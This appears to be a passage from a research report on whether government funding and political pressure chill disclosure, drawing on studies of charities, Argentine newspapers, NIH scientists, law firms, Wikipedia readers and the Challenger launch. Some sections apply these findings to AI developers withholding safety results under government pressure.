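A 1998 survey covered 1,236 American religious congregations. About 3 percent of congregations nationally received government money for social services. Of these, 59 percent took part in at least one of eight political activities, such as registering voters or hosting a candidate, compared with 41 percent of other congregations. After adjustment for size, theology, race, income and other differences, funded congregations were still more active on all eight measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only four. Their odds of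 having a group that organised or joined a demonstration were about 3.6 times those of unfunded congregations.

The other sample consisted of 229 charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul. Researchers first interviewed them in 1980 and were still following 156 of them in 1994. Between 1980 and 1984, 35 percent of the charities that received government money lobbied, compared with 13 percent of those that did not. Chaves and colleagues ran twelve regressions, using three measures of funding in each of four periods. Funding predicted significantly more lobbying in three of the regressions and did not significantly predict it in the other nine.

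They concluded that government funding "does not suppress" political activity, but nine null results cannot establish that. For 1988 to 1992, their estimate implies that receiving any government money cut a charity's odds of lobbying by about a third. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 77 percent cut to a doubling, so the data are compatible with a large chilling effect in those years. The estimates for the other three periods lean towards a positive effect, and the results as a whole favour a positive effect or none.

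The biggest difficulty is that an outgoing charity is more likely both to apply for grants and to lobby. Chaves and colleagues adjusted for this with a scale of community involvement, which reduced the apparent effect of funding among congregations by a quarter on average. A better scale might have reduced it further. They also had no record of what the charities lobbied for, so a request for a larger grant counted the same as an attack on the agency that paid it. Few of the congregations depended on government money, and only seven received more than a tenth of their income from it.

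Some charities were nervous about lobbying while they took government money. Chaves and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which 68 percent of charity executives wrongly believed that government funding barred their organisations from lobbying. They also describe a charity for children with intellectual disabilities that split in two so that one half could lobby while the other held more than $4 million in state contracts. A researcher who compared the two halves would find that the funded one did not lobby, even though the split had allowed the lobbying to continue.

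Later American studies mostly found similar results. Lu's *Fear the Government?* (2016) pooled 218 effect sizes from 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Pooling reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share. Nearly any study of this kind has the problem that an outgoing charity may be more likely both to get government money and to advocate.

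In *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, Kim, MacIndoe and Faulk (2025) sorted 19 kinds of advocacy into partnership with government, contributions that supplement its work, and adversarial pressure on it. Charities that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three. This is the best evidence from charities against a chilling effect, although a charity can put pressure on an agency without revealing anything the agency hoped to hide.

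European results are less reassuring. *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?* (Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire, 2017) used the European Union's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their lobbying spending. Those that got a larger share of their budgets from governments spent less on lobbying, and the effect was statistically significant and substantial. Spending figures can show a partial cut in lobbying, which the yes-or-no questions in most of the Chaves data would miss. But organisations could have reasons other than fear for spending less. If a grant pays only for a specified service, an organisation that depends on grants has little money left for lobbying.

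Public money may also change how charities argue. Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, in *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, cite evidence that charities more dependent on public money prefer cooperative tactics to confrontation. In Norway, *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) compares surveys of national voluntary organisations from 1983 and 2013, with 1,120 and 933 responses. In the later survey, the amount of public funding an organisation received was more closely linked to how much contact it had with the authorities. The response rate fell from 68 to 28 percent, which weakens the comparison, and frequent contact doesn't show that an organisation often criticises the authorities. Penney's conformity theory would predict a change in tone, such as a move from public protests to private meetings, but an organisation that made this change would look just as active as before.

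### Argentine newspapers and government advertising

*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of every front page from that period dealt with corruption in the sitting national government. The study compared this with the government's monthly spending on advertising in each newspaper.

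Governments give more advertising to friendly newspapers, which are also less critical of them, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence that advertising changes coverage. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore compared each newspaper's coverage in different months under the same president, after adjusting for anything that affected all four newspapers in a given month. When advertising rose by one standard deviation (260,000 pesos, at a time when a peso was worth a dollar), the newspaper gave corruption 0.23 fewer front pages that month. This drop equals 18 percent of the standard deviation in coverage. Without the adjustment for newspaper and president, the relationship was more than twice as strong, so political sympathy accounts for over half of the raw correlation.

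The estimate depends on the method. In an earlier working paper, Di Tella and Franceschelli estimated the reduction at 0.31 of a front page. In the published article, allowing each newspaper's coverage to follow its own trend under each president lowers the figure to about 0.14, which is only marginally statistically significant.

In the study, advertising had no significant relationship with coverage of scandals in the police, the church and the trade unions. This coverage should have fallen too if newspapers had merely lost interest in scandal during months when advertising was plentiful. The evidence is suggestive at best, though, because the difference between the two estimates has a p-value of about 0.09 if they are treated as independent.

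Coverage could also affect advertising. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro*, which was not in the sample, reported a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province. The province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this violated the newspaper's right to free speech. Such retaliation would produce the same negative correlation even if no editor ever gave in. Tests of timing in the national data suggest that changes in advertising came before changes in coverage, but Di Tella and Franceschelli do not claim to have shown causation.

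They also could not see everything that newspapers held back. A scandal that no newspaper printed is missing from the data, and if all four newspapers softened their coverage equally, comparing them would not reveal it. The true effect could therefore be larger than the estimate.

Newspapers gave scandals less space, but there was no robust sign that advertising made them slower to report a scandal or less likely to break the story. This is probably because they would have lost readers by staying silent. At *Clarín* and *La Nación*, the two largest newspapers, circulation was higher in months with more corruption coverage. In a rough calculation that treats the correlations as causal, Di Tella and Franceschelli estimated that the government would have to spend 1.15 million pesos on advertising to remove one front page of corruption news, and that the newspaper would lose 2.07 million pesos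 in sales. The newspaper would break even only if it saved about half a peso in costs on each copy it no longer sold.

That bargain may be better than it looks, because the government had more to offer than advertising. *Clarín* got less than 5 percent of its advertising from the government in 2004, but its parent company benefited from a ten-year extension of its cable television licences and from a law limiting foreign ownership, which Congress passed when foreign creditors were threatening to take the company over. Government advertising may partly be a proxy for these larger favours.

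The results don't show that the newspapers most dependent on government advertising responded most strongly. *Página 12* got 29 percent of its advertising from the government. Its estimated response was about twice *Clarín*'s but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *Ámbito Financiero* had the strongest response, but there is no figure for its dependence.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | What researchers counted | Could it embarrass the payer? | Officials' freedom over payment | Result when state money was higher |
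|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contractors (Samuels) | Forecasts and speed of reporting | Rarely | Limited by detailed rules | More disclosure |
| US charities (Chaves and colleagues) | Whether they lobbied or took political action | Sometimes | Varied by grant | More activity, or no clear change |
| European NGOs (Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire) | Spending on lobbying | Sometimes | Varied by grant | Less spending |
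| Argentine newspapers (Di Tella and Franceschelli) | Front-page space for government corruption | Always | Very wide | Less coverage |

American contracting officers work under detailed regulations and must check a supplier's accounts. *Government procurement and corporate environmental policies* points out that breaking the government's requirements probably hurts a supplier more than breaking a private customer's, and the government may suspend or drop the supplier. A contractor is therefore safest keeping good records and reporting accurately. In Argentina, by contrast, officials could choose where to place advertisements without competitive bidding. In 2005 the government's media secretary said openly that the critical magazine *Noticias* would get none because of a "political decision".

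Whether the information embarrasses the payer probably matters at least as much. A minister has good reason to resent a bribery story, whereas a contracting officer has no reason to resent an earnings forecast and may welcome it as a sign that the supplier is solvent. Comparing coverage of government scandals with coverage of police or union scandals is especially helpful because the newspapers, the payer and the money were the same in both. The studies still can't separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of discretion, because Argentina had a great deal of both and none of the studies covers a payer that was easily embarrassed but tightly bound by rules.

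Much of the disagreement also comes from what the researchers counted. A charity can lobby for its own grant, and a company can publish a forecast to please investors, but a newspaper earns nothing from the government by printing a corruption story. Most of the American studies would have recorded no chilling effect even if funded charities had criticised less while asking for more money.

### Which setting is closest to an AI developer

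The best comparison depends on what the developer wants to say. Charities are the best comparison for lobbying, and studies of them suggest that a developer with government contracts will lobby as much as before or more, though perhaps less confrontationally. For routine safety reports, Samuels's contractors are a reasonable guide. If an agency insists on seeing test records, a developer could test more carefully and would then have more to publish, if the agency allowed it.

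A developer whose tests show that its model makes dangerous mistakes in military use is most like an Argentine newspaper with a corruption story. The finding would embarrass the Pentagon, which has wide discretion over its awards to AI developers because they fall outside the usual procurement regulations. As with *Clarín*, the government's most valuable favours are separate from its payments. Pressure can also spread to private customers. After *Noticias* sued the government for discrimination, its private advertising fell by half while its circulation kept growing, according to its editor. Lawyers warned of a similar informal boycott when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

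The analogy is weaker for other findings about dangerous capabilities. Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon does not necessarily embarrass the government, and officials may be eager to have it. It would be unwelcome mainly to officials who had argued that such models were safe or needed no regulation.

Developers also have different commercial motives from newspapers. A newspaper sells more copies by reporting other people's misconduct, while a developer would be reporting a fault in its own product and might stay silent even without government pressure. Nobody can therefore use the figure of 0.23 of a front page to estimate how many safety reports are missing.

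Competition probably kept the Argentine newspapers from suppressing stories altogether, since a rival could print whatever they left out. An AI developer may be the only one that knows about a risk it has found, so under the same pressure it could withhold the finding completely, where a newspaper would only have moved the story to an inside page. Outside testers make this less likely when they can examine the same model, but they seldom have access to a military version on a classified network.

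## Scientists and law firms after political attacks: surveys and before-and-after comparisons

Officials can pressure a whole profession by attacking a few of its members by name. After members of Congress criticised federal research grants in 2003, about half of the affected scientists who answered a survey began leaving sensitive words out of their applications, and about one in six dropped a study. They blamed the criticism for these changes, but they had been its targets, so their answers don't show how it affected other scientists. After President Trump penalised several law firms in 2025, the largest American firms handled a much smaller share of lawsuits against the government. Trump had not attacked many of these firms, but the figures don't record why the share fell.

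### Scientists whose grants Congress criticised

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research. Four of the five concerned sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, many of them for research on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative lobbying group, the Traditional Values Coalition, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant and cancelled none.

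For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the scientists who led these projects how they had reacted. Kempner interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162, and 82 replied.

| What scientists reported | Share of the 82 who replied |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
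| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed jobs or left the country | 5% (four people) |
| Felt pride at being on the list | 10% |
| Felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger | 37% |

Most of the scientists who changed their wording considered the changes cosmetic. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. NIH staff often recommended such changes. But the new wording made the research harder to find in the NIH's public database. Kempner could not use keyword searches to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because some relabelled projects would have looked as if they had been cancelled.

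About one in ten scientists said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finishing and publicising their work, but even they censored themselves. Kempner does not report how many scientists changed nothing, though it can't have been more than about half, since about half removed words.

The scientists were more worried about their field than about themselves. Fifty-five percent agreed that the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34 percent thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected self-censorship to protect them. If so, a survey that asks people whether they fear a penalty will miss some who have already changed their behaviour to avoid it.

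The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. About 42 people said they had removed words. The true share would be 26 percent if none of the 80 people who didn't reply had done so, and 75 percent if all of them had. For dropped studies, the same calculation gives 9 to 58 percent. The bias could go either way. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the study.

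Respondents also had to recall decisions from two or three years earlier, and the study had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. Some respondents would have changed topics anyway. The Bush administration was also putting pressure on the field in other ways, for example by refusing foreign-aid money to HIV researchers who worked with organisations thought to assist sex workers. Kempner accepts that the study cannot establish causation. Still, no one had lost a grant, so the scientists who dropped studies were not simply reacting to a loss of money.

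Lost funding is much harder to rule out as an explanation for 2025, when federal agencies terminated thousands of research grants. In a March 2025 poll of readers by the journal Nature, about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who responded said they were considering leaving the United States. Readers chose whether to take part, and worried scientists had more reason to respond. The poll also asked about leaving the country, not about dropping a topic or withholding a result, and a scientist who has lost funding may move abroad to keep publishing. To find a chilling effect in 2025, a survey would have to separate scientists who lost grants from those who kept them, and ask the second group what they had stopped proposing.

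### The orders against law firms

Between February and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders or memos against seven law firms, most of which had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders used several powers the government also holds over AI developers. They sought to strip lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also put pressure on clients by requiring all government contractors to disclose any business with the firms, as Field and Sherman (2026) point out in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Institute for Justice*. The administration defended the orders as a way to curb a "weaponised" legal system.

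Nine law firms made deals with the White House, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work. Only one of them, Paul Weiss, had been the subject of an order, and it promised $40 million. The other eight promised $900 million to avoid becoming targets. A federal agency had already questioned several of the eight about their diversity programmes, so they had some reason to expect trouble. But their reaction fits the prediction that punishing one company changes what others do.

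Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the district courts. On May 2, 2025, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the order against Perkins Coie violated the First, Fifth and Sixth Amendments, and permanently blocked it. She described the order as "an unprecedented attack" on the principles that keep lawyers independent (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

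The government appealed. On March 2, 2026, it moved to drop the Perkins Coie appeal, but it changed its mind the next day without explanation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A three-judge panel heard the four cases together on May 14. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that the government's best hopes were a dissent from Judge Neomi Rao and a revival of the orders' sections on security clearances. Rao questioned whether precedent allowed the court to decide the clearance dispute. The Perkins Coie case was still open in late July.

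Howell confirmed on May 20, 2025 that the injunction protected only Perkins Coie. The ruling could encourage firms that had not sued, but if the president issued an order against one of them, that firm would have to go to court itself.

The deals did not give the firms lasting safety either. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled, along with the four that had sued, for their communications with the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. More than a year after settling, some of the firms still feared an executive order if they resisted, according to a New York Times report quoted in Masnick (2026), *paul weiss*.

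### Did other firms stop suing the government?

Reuters examined which firms handled lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people most often use to challenge federal agencies. The 50 highest-grossing firms handled almost 9 percent of these cases in Trump's first term but only 3 percent in the second, according to Best Law Firms' *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law*. Reuters also found that 46 of the 50 had removed or altered references to diversity on their websites, and 17 had deleted immigration and racial justice from their descriptions of pro bono work.

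The changes to the firms' websites are weaker evidence than the lawsuits. A firm can delete the word "immigration" and keep its immigrant clients, much as the scientists in Kempner's study kept researching sex workers but described the work differently. The firms also had a legal reason to remove references to diversity, because the administration was investigating such programmes as possible discrimination.

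The lawsuit figures have a different problem, which is that large firms' share can fall just because more small firms sue. beSpacific's *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies*, a repost of a press investigation, reports that firms with fewer than 500 lawyers made up nearly 90 percent of those suing the government in the second term up to mid-September 2025, compared with 60 percent in the same part of the first term. The share of larger firms therefore fell from 40 percent to a little over 10. But the number of suits against executive orders had more than quadrupled. If the number of firms suing had also quadrupled, from 100 to 400, about 40 large firms would have sued in each period, and their share would have fallen only because more small firms sued. However, the investigation also found that large firms were bringing fewer cases in absolute terms, so some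 of them did withdraw.

Large firms may have been less needed because many small firms worked with well-organised nonprofits such as the American Civil Liberties Union. But more than a dozen lawyers and nonprofit leaders told ProPublica that some of the largest firms had refused to represent clients challenging the administration. One of them, Winston & Strawn, had not been the subject of an order. It declined to represent FBI agents, and three people who knew of the matter said it turned down several similar cases in quick succession. The agents first sued in early February 2025, before Trump had acted against any law firm. If Winston refused at that point, the orders can't have been the cause, and the firm was responding to a more general fear of the president.

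The timing also makes it hard to improve on the press counts. Trump issued his first memo against a firm five weeks after the inauguration, so there is almost no period in his second term when large firms didn't face the threat of an order. A comparison with his first term would also reflect everything else that changed over eight years, including the firms' clients and the policies people were suing over.

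The counts also don't show the firms' motives. Bloomberg Government's column *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up to Trump* suggests that firms wanted to avoid Trump's anger, but calls this a guess. Some firms that made deals still oppose the administration in court. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals* reports that Milbank partners helped challenge Trump's tariffs and defended two New Jersey cities in immigration policy disputes. It also reports nonprofits' complaints that some large firms no longer return their calls. The refusals and the fall in cases together make a chilling effect likely among large firms, but nobody can say how much of the drop from 9 to 3 percent it explains.

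Better evidence may eventually come from a lawsuit by the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, over what it calls a policy of intimidating law firms. The government did not dispute that the retaliation claims were valid in form, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President*, but argued that the association had no standing to sue. Judge Amir Ali rejected that argument on March 31, 2026, finding that the association had plausibly alleged "a realistic threat of sanctions", according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the association still has to prove them.

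### Wikipedia readers after the surveillance revelations

With more data from before an event, a researcher can check whether behaviour was already changing. Penney did this in *Chilling Effects* (2016), using Wikipedia traffic from before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the National Security Agency. Penney tracked views of 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. Reading these articles is legal, but a reader might worry about being watched.

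The method is called an interrupted time series. In its simplest form, a researcher fits this equation to the monthly figures:

*views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event*

Here *after* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and *months since the event* stays at 0 until the event happens. *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend before the event, *c* is the sudden change at the event, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make *c* negative. If *d* is also negative, the effect is growing.

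Penney found that monthly views climbed to about 3 million just before the revelations, fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and then trended downward. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

But traffic had been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the series, so the fall returned it to a level it had reached before the revelations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic just before June by drawing interest to terrorism, in which case some decline would have followed anyway. The comparison articles don't correct for this, because a bombing sends few extra readers to pages on unrelated subjects. The data also left out Wikipedia's mobile site at a time when readers were moving to phones, which could explain a gradual decline but not easily a sudden one. Page views don't show why any particular person stopped reading.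 The decline fits Penney's later theory, that people conform to what others are doing, as well as it fits fear of punishment.

The study is better than the law-firm counts at separating a sudden change from a gradual one, and better than Kempner's survey at avoiding errors caused by faulty memory. It is worse than either at identifying who changed their behaviour.

### What a study of AI developers would need

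An interrupted time series needs many observations on each side of the event, and a frontier developer releases only a handful of major models a year. A researcher would do better to count individual test results rather than models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the publication rate from 80 to 60 percent, the study would need about 80 results from each side of the event. It would need more if results about the same model tend to be published or withheld together.

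A before-and-after comparison would need an event that didn't coincide with other changes affecting disclosure. The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic arrived ten days after the executive order that created classified testing. If developers published less that summer, the dates alone could not show whether they feared another letter or were complying with new secrecy rules.

The scientists Kempner surveyed changed their wording three times as often as they dropped studies. Researchers studying AI developers should therefore compare dated drafts of safety reports with the published versions and record who asked for each cut. If a company deleted a paragraph on military errors after a call from its government-sales team, that would be much better evidence that government power discouraged disclosure than a shorter report alone.

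A staff survey could cover findings that never reached a draft. It should ask about specific acts, such as whether they have removed a result or decided against running a test, and it should include companies that the government has not punished. AI employees have described a chilling effect in court statements, but people willing to sign such statements are probably less afraid than their colleagues. The survey should not collect names, so that a subpoena could not expose anyone.

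Even anonymous respondents may hesitate to admit that they withheld information about a danger. One solution is a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I left a finding out of a report because of how officials might react". The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of people to whom the fifth statement applies, without asking anyone to admit it directly. However, the estimate is imprecise. With 400 respondents whose answers typically vary by about one item, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the survey could detect widespread self-censorship but would probably miss it if only one employee in ten was withholding findings.

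## Contractors who warned about danger: the Challenger launch and defence whistleblowers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA officials objected, and later that evening the company's managers reversed the advice. Investigators were able to examine many of the memos and phone calls behind the reversal, which they can rarely do when a company drops a warning. Scholars still disagree about why the managers changed the advice.

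### The joint and its seals

Thiokol won the booster contract in 1973, when NASA estimated its value at $800 million, and was still the only supplier in 1986. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring was meant to hold back the hot gas if the first failed.

A 1977 test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, when Thiokol had expected it to close. At first NASA, the customer, was more alarmed than its contractor. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle,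 but flights continued.

Hot gas damaged an O-ring on a flight in 1981, and such damage became common from 1984. In January 1985, after a launch with the rings at 53°F, the coldest yet, engineers found jet-black soot beyond the first ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, but that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". The company then tested how well the rubber sprang back to fill a widening gap. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the tests, it stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

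In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Nine days earlier he had warned in another memo that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the seals soon. In that earlier memo, Thiokol's dependence on the government was a reason to deal with the danger.

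Thiokol set up a task force, but engineers soon complained that their own company was obstructing it. One of them, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and described eight to ten engineers struggling with paperwork and uncooperative colleagues. Boisjoly wrote that even NASA thought the team was being blocked. In December, Marshall discouraged attention to the problem. Its engineering director wanted old problems closed, and Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo proposing to close this one while the task force was still looking for a fix. Russell told the Commission that he wrote the memo because he "was asked to do it."

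Few people elsewhere in NASA knew how serious the problem had become, and John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, later called the joint's seal "the secret seal". Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. The officials in charge of launches never heard about the constraint or the waivers.

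### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall to the low twenties overnight. At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a teleconference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Mulloy replied that the data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later accepted that he might have said the new limit could delay the launch until April. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, at first supported the engineers, then asked for five minutes off the call.

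The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch.

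A NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, points out that Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so people at the other sites didn't know its engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know people at the other sites had been expecting NASA to call off the launch.

In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay and said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy spoke to the head of the shuttle programme around midnight without mentioning the O-rings. The launch director later told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

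The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. That night the participants compared only the flights with damaged joints, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been less than half a percent. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, and customer pressure that night did not cause that failure.

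### Did the customer silence the contractor?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The managers reconsidered only after NASA objected, which supports this conclusion. But no witness the Commission quoted described a threat to the contract. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

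Lund gave a different explanation, saying that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, as Boisjoly had said when NASA asked him to quantify his concern. A customer can therefore defeat a warning without threatening anyone, by demanding more proof than early evidence of a danger can provide.

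Vaughan, a sociologist, began her research expecting to find misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes how she checked the most controversial of the rule violations the Commission had identified and found that the officials had followed NASA's rules. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. She explains it as the "normalization of deviance". Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a cause and judged the risk acceptable, and they used that judgement as the starting point for the next assessment. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but no catastrophe.

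Critics think Vaughan's account excuses the managers too easily. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson objects that it portrays the decision as routine business carried out by administrators merely following bureaucratic habit.

Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the Commission does. Marshall and Thiokol accepted damaged seals on flight after flight, and for much of that time Marshall's engineers were pressing the contractor to take the problem more seriously. Her theory explains the reversal less well. By 8:45 p.m. the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal, and a vice president had endorsed their conclusion. Thiokol's managers did find a technical argument during the break, which was that a ring with a large piece cut out of it had still sealed in a test. But they probably would not have looked for one if NASA had accepted the first recommendation.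 Vaughan herself writes that NASA's managers were unusually harsh that night and intimidated the contractor's staff. Most likely, pressure from NASA, their customer, caused Thiokol's managers to reverse the recommendation, and years of accepted damage allowed them to give way without believing they were gambling with lives.

It is less clear that this was a chilling effect, which requires fear of a penalty. The managers may have deferred to NASA because they respected its technical judgement. Thiokol was also the sole supplier, and the official it was dealing with had said he would not overrule it. Under the expected-cost model, a company in that position should be among the most willing to speak.

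### What happened to the engineers

Boisjoly and McDonald both testified to the Commission. Thiokol told Congress that it took pride in its employees' candour, but Boisjoly alleged that the company tried to discredit him, threatened his job and took him off the accident investigation. His lawyers quoted the company's president, Charles Locke, as saying it was best for everyone to remove the witnesses from daily contact with NASA because they were being "somewhat critical" of the agency. This is the most direct evidence in the case that the company restricted employees for NASA's sake, although no court ever questioned Locke about it.

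Government power also helped one of the engineers. After Thiokol demoted McDonald, Representative Edward Markey proposed barring the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

Boisjoly, who said the disaster had left him with post-traumatic stress, never resumed his career there and later lectured on engineering ethics. He sued Thiokol twice, first for himself and then on the government's behalf. The Justice Department declined to join the second suit, which sought $4 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Justice Dept. Won’t Join Thiokol Suit*. Winder (1988), a federal judge in Utah, dismissed both suits in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*. The judge found that threatening an employee's job and attacking his reputation was "not desirable behavior", but wasn't outrageous enough to count as intentional infliction of emotional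 distress. The criminal laws against intimidating witnesses gave Boisjoly no right to sue. The suit on the government's behalf failed because NASA already knew about the seals and had pressed for the launch anyway, so Thiokol had not defrauded it.

### Laws that protect or reward a warning

Boisjoly did not sue under any law written to protect whistleblowers at contractors. Two such laws now exist: 10 U.S.C. § 4701, which covers employees of Pentagon and NASA contractors, and 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which covers employees of contractors to most civilian agencies. Both forbid employers to fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. Whether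 these laws protect staff at AI developers is a separate question.

That wording could still cause trouble for someone with an early warning. Boisjoly's concern was substantial, but he couldn't quantify it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests broadening the test to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

The laws protect reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company managers responsible for handling misconduct, but not to journalists or the public. In 2006 Michael DeKort, a former Lockheed Martin engineer, posted a YouTube video about defects in refitted Coast Guard patrol boats. Neither law would protect such a video. DeKort also sued, and in 2010 a judge dismissed one of his claims for lack of jurisdiction,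 as ndtexblog reported in *Judge O’Connor Tosses False Claims Act Claim Against Northrop Grumman*.

One provision bars an employer from retaliating even at a government official's request, unless the official has the authority to give a binding order and does so. This would help an engineer whose company punished him to please the Pentagon, but not the company itself, because neither law stops an agency from giving its business to another company after an unwelcome report.

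An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. The laws exempt the intelligence agencies and don't protect their contractors' employees who make disclosures about the agencies' activities.

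The Pentagon's inspector general closes most reprisal complaints from contractors' employees without a full investigation and substantiates few of the rest. This could mean that most complaints are weak, that reprisals are hard to prove, or that investigators are too cautious. A low number of complaints would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that companies rarely retaliate or that employees are too frightened to report anything.

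The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated the government. The Department of Justice can recover three times the damages plus penalties. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government joins the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department decides whether to join.

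As Boisjoly discovered, the Act is of little use when the customer already knows about the danger. The Supreme Court said in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying in full when it knows a company has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to its decision to pay. The Act therefore rewards people who expose what a contractor has hidden from an agency, but offers little to those who object to a risk the agency has chosen to accept.

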